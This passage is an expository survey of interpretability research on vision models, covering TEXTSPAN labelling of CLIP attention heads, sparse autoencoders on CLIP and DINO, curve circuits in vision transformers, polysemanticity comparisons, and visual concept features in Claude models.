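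They split these attention terms further, by head and by patch. Their TEXTSPAN method labels each head with descriptions from a pool of 3,498 sentences, which they generated mostly with ChatGPT. Several of one head's labels named places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". Another head's labels were about the number of people or objects in the picture, and a third's were about letters of the alphabet.

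To check the labels, the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along its 60 chosen descriptions, and replaced everything else with its average. The large version of CLIP still classified 72.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.3% normally. The descriptions therefore capture most of what the heads contribute to classification, but this doesn't show that each label is right.

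The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and waterbirds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and models are known to often classify the bird by its background. To correct this, Gandelsman and colleagues then used the labels to find the heads associated with location and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, as reported in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

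| CLIP model | Unchanged | Ten random heads replaced (best of five tries) | Location heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Knowing what the heads do helped in all three models. ViT-L improved by 25 points, but the best of the random choices also gave a 10-point improvement. The largest model, ViT-H, gained only 6 points.

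The split by patch produced a map of which parts of a picture supported a description. On 4,276 pictures with hand-drawn outlines, these maps overlapped with the outlines by 54.5% on average, compared with 47.5% for the best of the earlier methods tested.

Some heads had no clear role, and the method measured only direct contributions to the output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt later studied how neurons affect the output through other parts of the model. They described each neuron's effect as a combination of a few text descriptions, which they used to generate adversarial examples automatically.

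The first CLIP study was not quite possible when Distill paused, because it relied on the division of attention into separate heads from Anthropic's first transformer paper, which appeared that December. Feature visualization and the other tools from the Circuits thread would not have been enough, since none of them dealt with attention heads. A researcher could have done most of the study in 2022. ChatGPT did not exist for most of that year, but TEXTSPAN also worked without it, though less accurately, using a list of common English words.

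### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO

By 2025 Prisma covered more than 75 models and included over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Some were trained on DINO, a vision transformer that learns from pictures without labels or captions. The features in these autoencoders cannot come from human categories in the training data, so DINO is a useful comparison with CLIP.

Joseph and colleagues found that these autoencoders were much less sparse than those for language models. An autoencoder for a version of CLIP used more than 500 features to describe each patch, whereas those for GPT-2 Small used 12 to 74 per token. Using so many features weakens the method's main attraction, because a person can examine a dozen features for one position but not 500. When the researchers limited the number to 64 or 128, some of the features were still polysemantic.

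Part of the difference may come from how the two models divide their input. CLIP cuts a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens. At 500 features per patch, a picture has about 25,000 features. A full-length text in GPT-2 has about 12,000 to 76,000, so the totals are comparable even though each patch has far more features than each token. Joseph and colleagues also considered that images may contain more information, and that researchers might do better with training methods designed for vision than with the ones they had adapted from language.

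Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing some of a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation sometimes lowered the model's loss, a measure of its error. This was surprising because an approximation would normally make a model slightly worse. In CLIP, the effect was clearest for the class token in later layers. The researchers suggested that the autoencoder removes noise, but they had not established the mechanism. Until someone does, a low loss is poor evidence that an autoencoder has faithfully copied what the model was doing.

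### A curve circuit in a transformer

The Circuits thread had claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but all its examples came from convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the 2025 study with about 6,600 hand-labelled features, tested the claim on transformers. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of an ordinary vision transformer, CLIP, and DINOv2 (a successor to DINO).

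In the ordinary vision transformer, Kim and colleagues found curve detectors using the same test as the circuits researchers. Each detector responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. Other features reflected the transformer's design. One early feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell inside a single patch. A convolutional network applies its filters to overlapping regions, so it is less likely to miss a corner because of its position.

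They next worked out how features in one layer affect those in the next. They estimated the importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d as

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where m is the output they wanted to explain and u₀ is the typical value of u. The last factor is how far u is from normal in this picture. The other two estimate how much that changes d, and how much the change in d alters the output. To keep the circuits small, they averaged each feature over all patches and left out the details of attention.

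The circuit for one curve detector resembled those in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features combined into a line detector, lines into a simple curve detector, and lines and curves into a more complex one. This is the best evidence here that universality extends beyond convolutional networks. But Kim and colleagues only estimated the connections from gradients, so the evidence is weaker than that for InceptionV1's curve circuits, which researchers had rebuilt by hand.

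They measured how well their circuits explained the models' classifications with a score called faithfulness:

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

If the correct class scores 10 with the whole model, 2 with every feature set to its typical value, and 9 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. The table shows faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

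| Model | Random features | Best circuit of neurons | Best circuit of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% |

One circuit showed that the ordinary transformer partly recognized freight cars by their graffiti. For freight cars and six other classes, removing a misleading feature made the model better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

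The labels depended on human judgement, and the circuits do not explain what the attention and feed-forward layers do. Still, the numbers make this the clearest case where a newer method mattered. In 2021 researchers could have looked for curve detectors among a vision transformer's neurons, and might have found some. But a circuit made of neurons would have explained much less, particularly in CLIP, where neuron circuits did little better than randomly chosen features.

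### Are vision transformers more polysemantic?

Kim and colleagues also wrote that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. If so, the circuits group's methods would have worked less well on the newer models even if its members had kept studying images. Kim and colleagues did not measure this themselves but cited three earlier papers. Two of these are Anthropic studies, one of small language models and one of artificial models built to show superposition, and neither compares the two kinds of vision model.

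The third is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), in which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues studied networks of both kinds. They scored polysemanticity by collecting the images that most activate a neuron, converting them to vectors with a separate model such as CLIP, and sorting them into two groups. If g₁ and g₂ are the sums of the vectors in each group, the score is

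1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

If both groups show dogs, their sums point in nearly the same direction and the score is close to 0. If one group shows dogs and the other shows cars, the score is higher.

Dreyer and colleagues found several polysemantic neurons in VGG-16, a convolutional network. They also reported that wider and more accurate models tend to have more specialized neurons. A comparison between architectures could therefore be misleading if one model is wider or more accurate than the other.

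Other research confirms that convolutional networks have many polysemantic neurons. *PURE* (2024) used a similar sorting method on a layer of 2,048 neurons and found that a few hundred seemed more polysemantic than the rest. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a way to split such a channel into several that each respond to one concept. *DUNE* (2026) aims to separate polysemantic neurons without making a model's predictions worse.

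The evidence that neurons in vision transformers are hard to interpret is stronger than the evidence that they are harder to interpret than neurons in convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues rated a random mix of neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. However, the neurons in this test were apparently the individual numbers in the residual stream, and little pushes a network to give each of those a separate meaning. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network, each neuron passes through a ReLU, which makes the network more likely to use the neurons separately. It would be fairer to compare them with neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, where Ghiasi and colleagues got their clearest pictures.

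*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave a similar result for CLIP and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text. The autoencoders' units scored higher than the models' own neurons for responding to a single thing. The advantage shrank when image similarity was measured with a different model, so its size depends partly on which model is used.

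### Drawings made of code

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers studied visual concepts in language models rather than vision models. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and found features that respond to the same concept in prose, faces typed in text characters and SVG code.

These features depended on context. An "@" sign did not activate the eye feature by itself, but it did after a few lines that suggested the top of a face. In SVG code, a circle activated the eye feature only if it came after a circle for the head. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the response disappeared, even though in some cases the finished drawing would look much the same. When they moved the lines for the mouth away from the eyes in a drawing of a dog, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's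 red collar.

This sensitivity to order arises because language models process text from beginning to end. When Claude reaches the first circle in the code, it cannot use information that comes later. An ordinary vision transformer has access to all the patches at once, so it would not have this difficulty.

The features also affected what the model drew. When the researchers suppressed a feature associated with saying "smile", Sonnet 4.5 drew a frowning face, and with moderate suppression it drew a straight mouth. Strengthening a cat feature added ears and whiskers. These interventions are stronger evidence than the activations alone because they show that the model can use the features to draw as well as to recognize drawings.

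Anthropic presented the work as preliminary and relied on selected examples. Nobody could have done this study in 2021 with the circuits group's tools, because it required sparse autoencoders and a language model that could draw competently in code.
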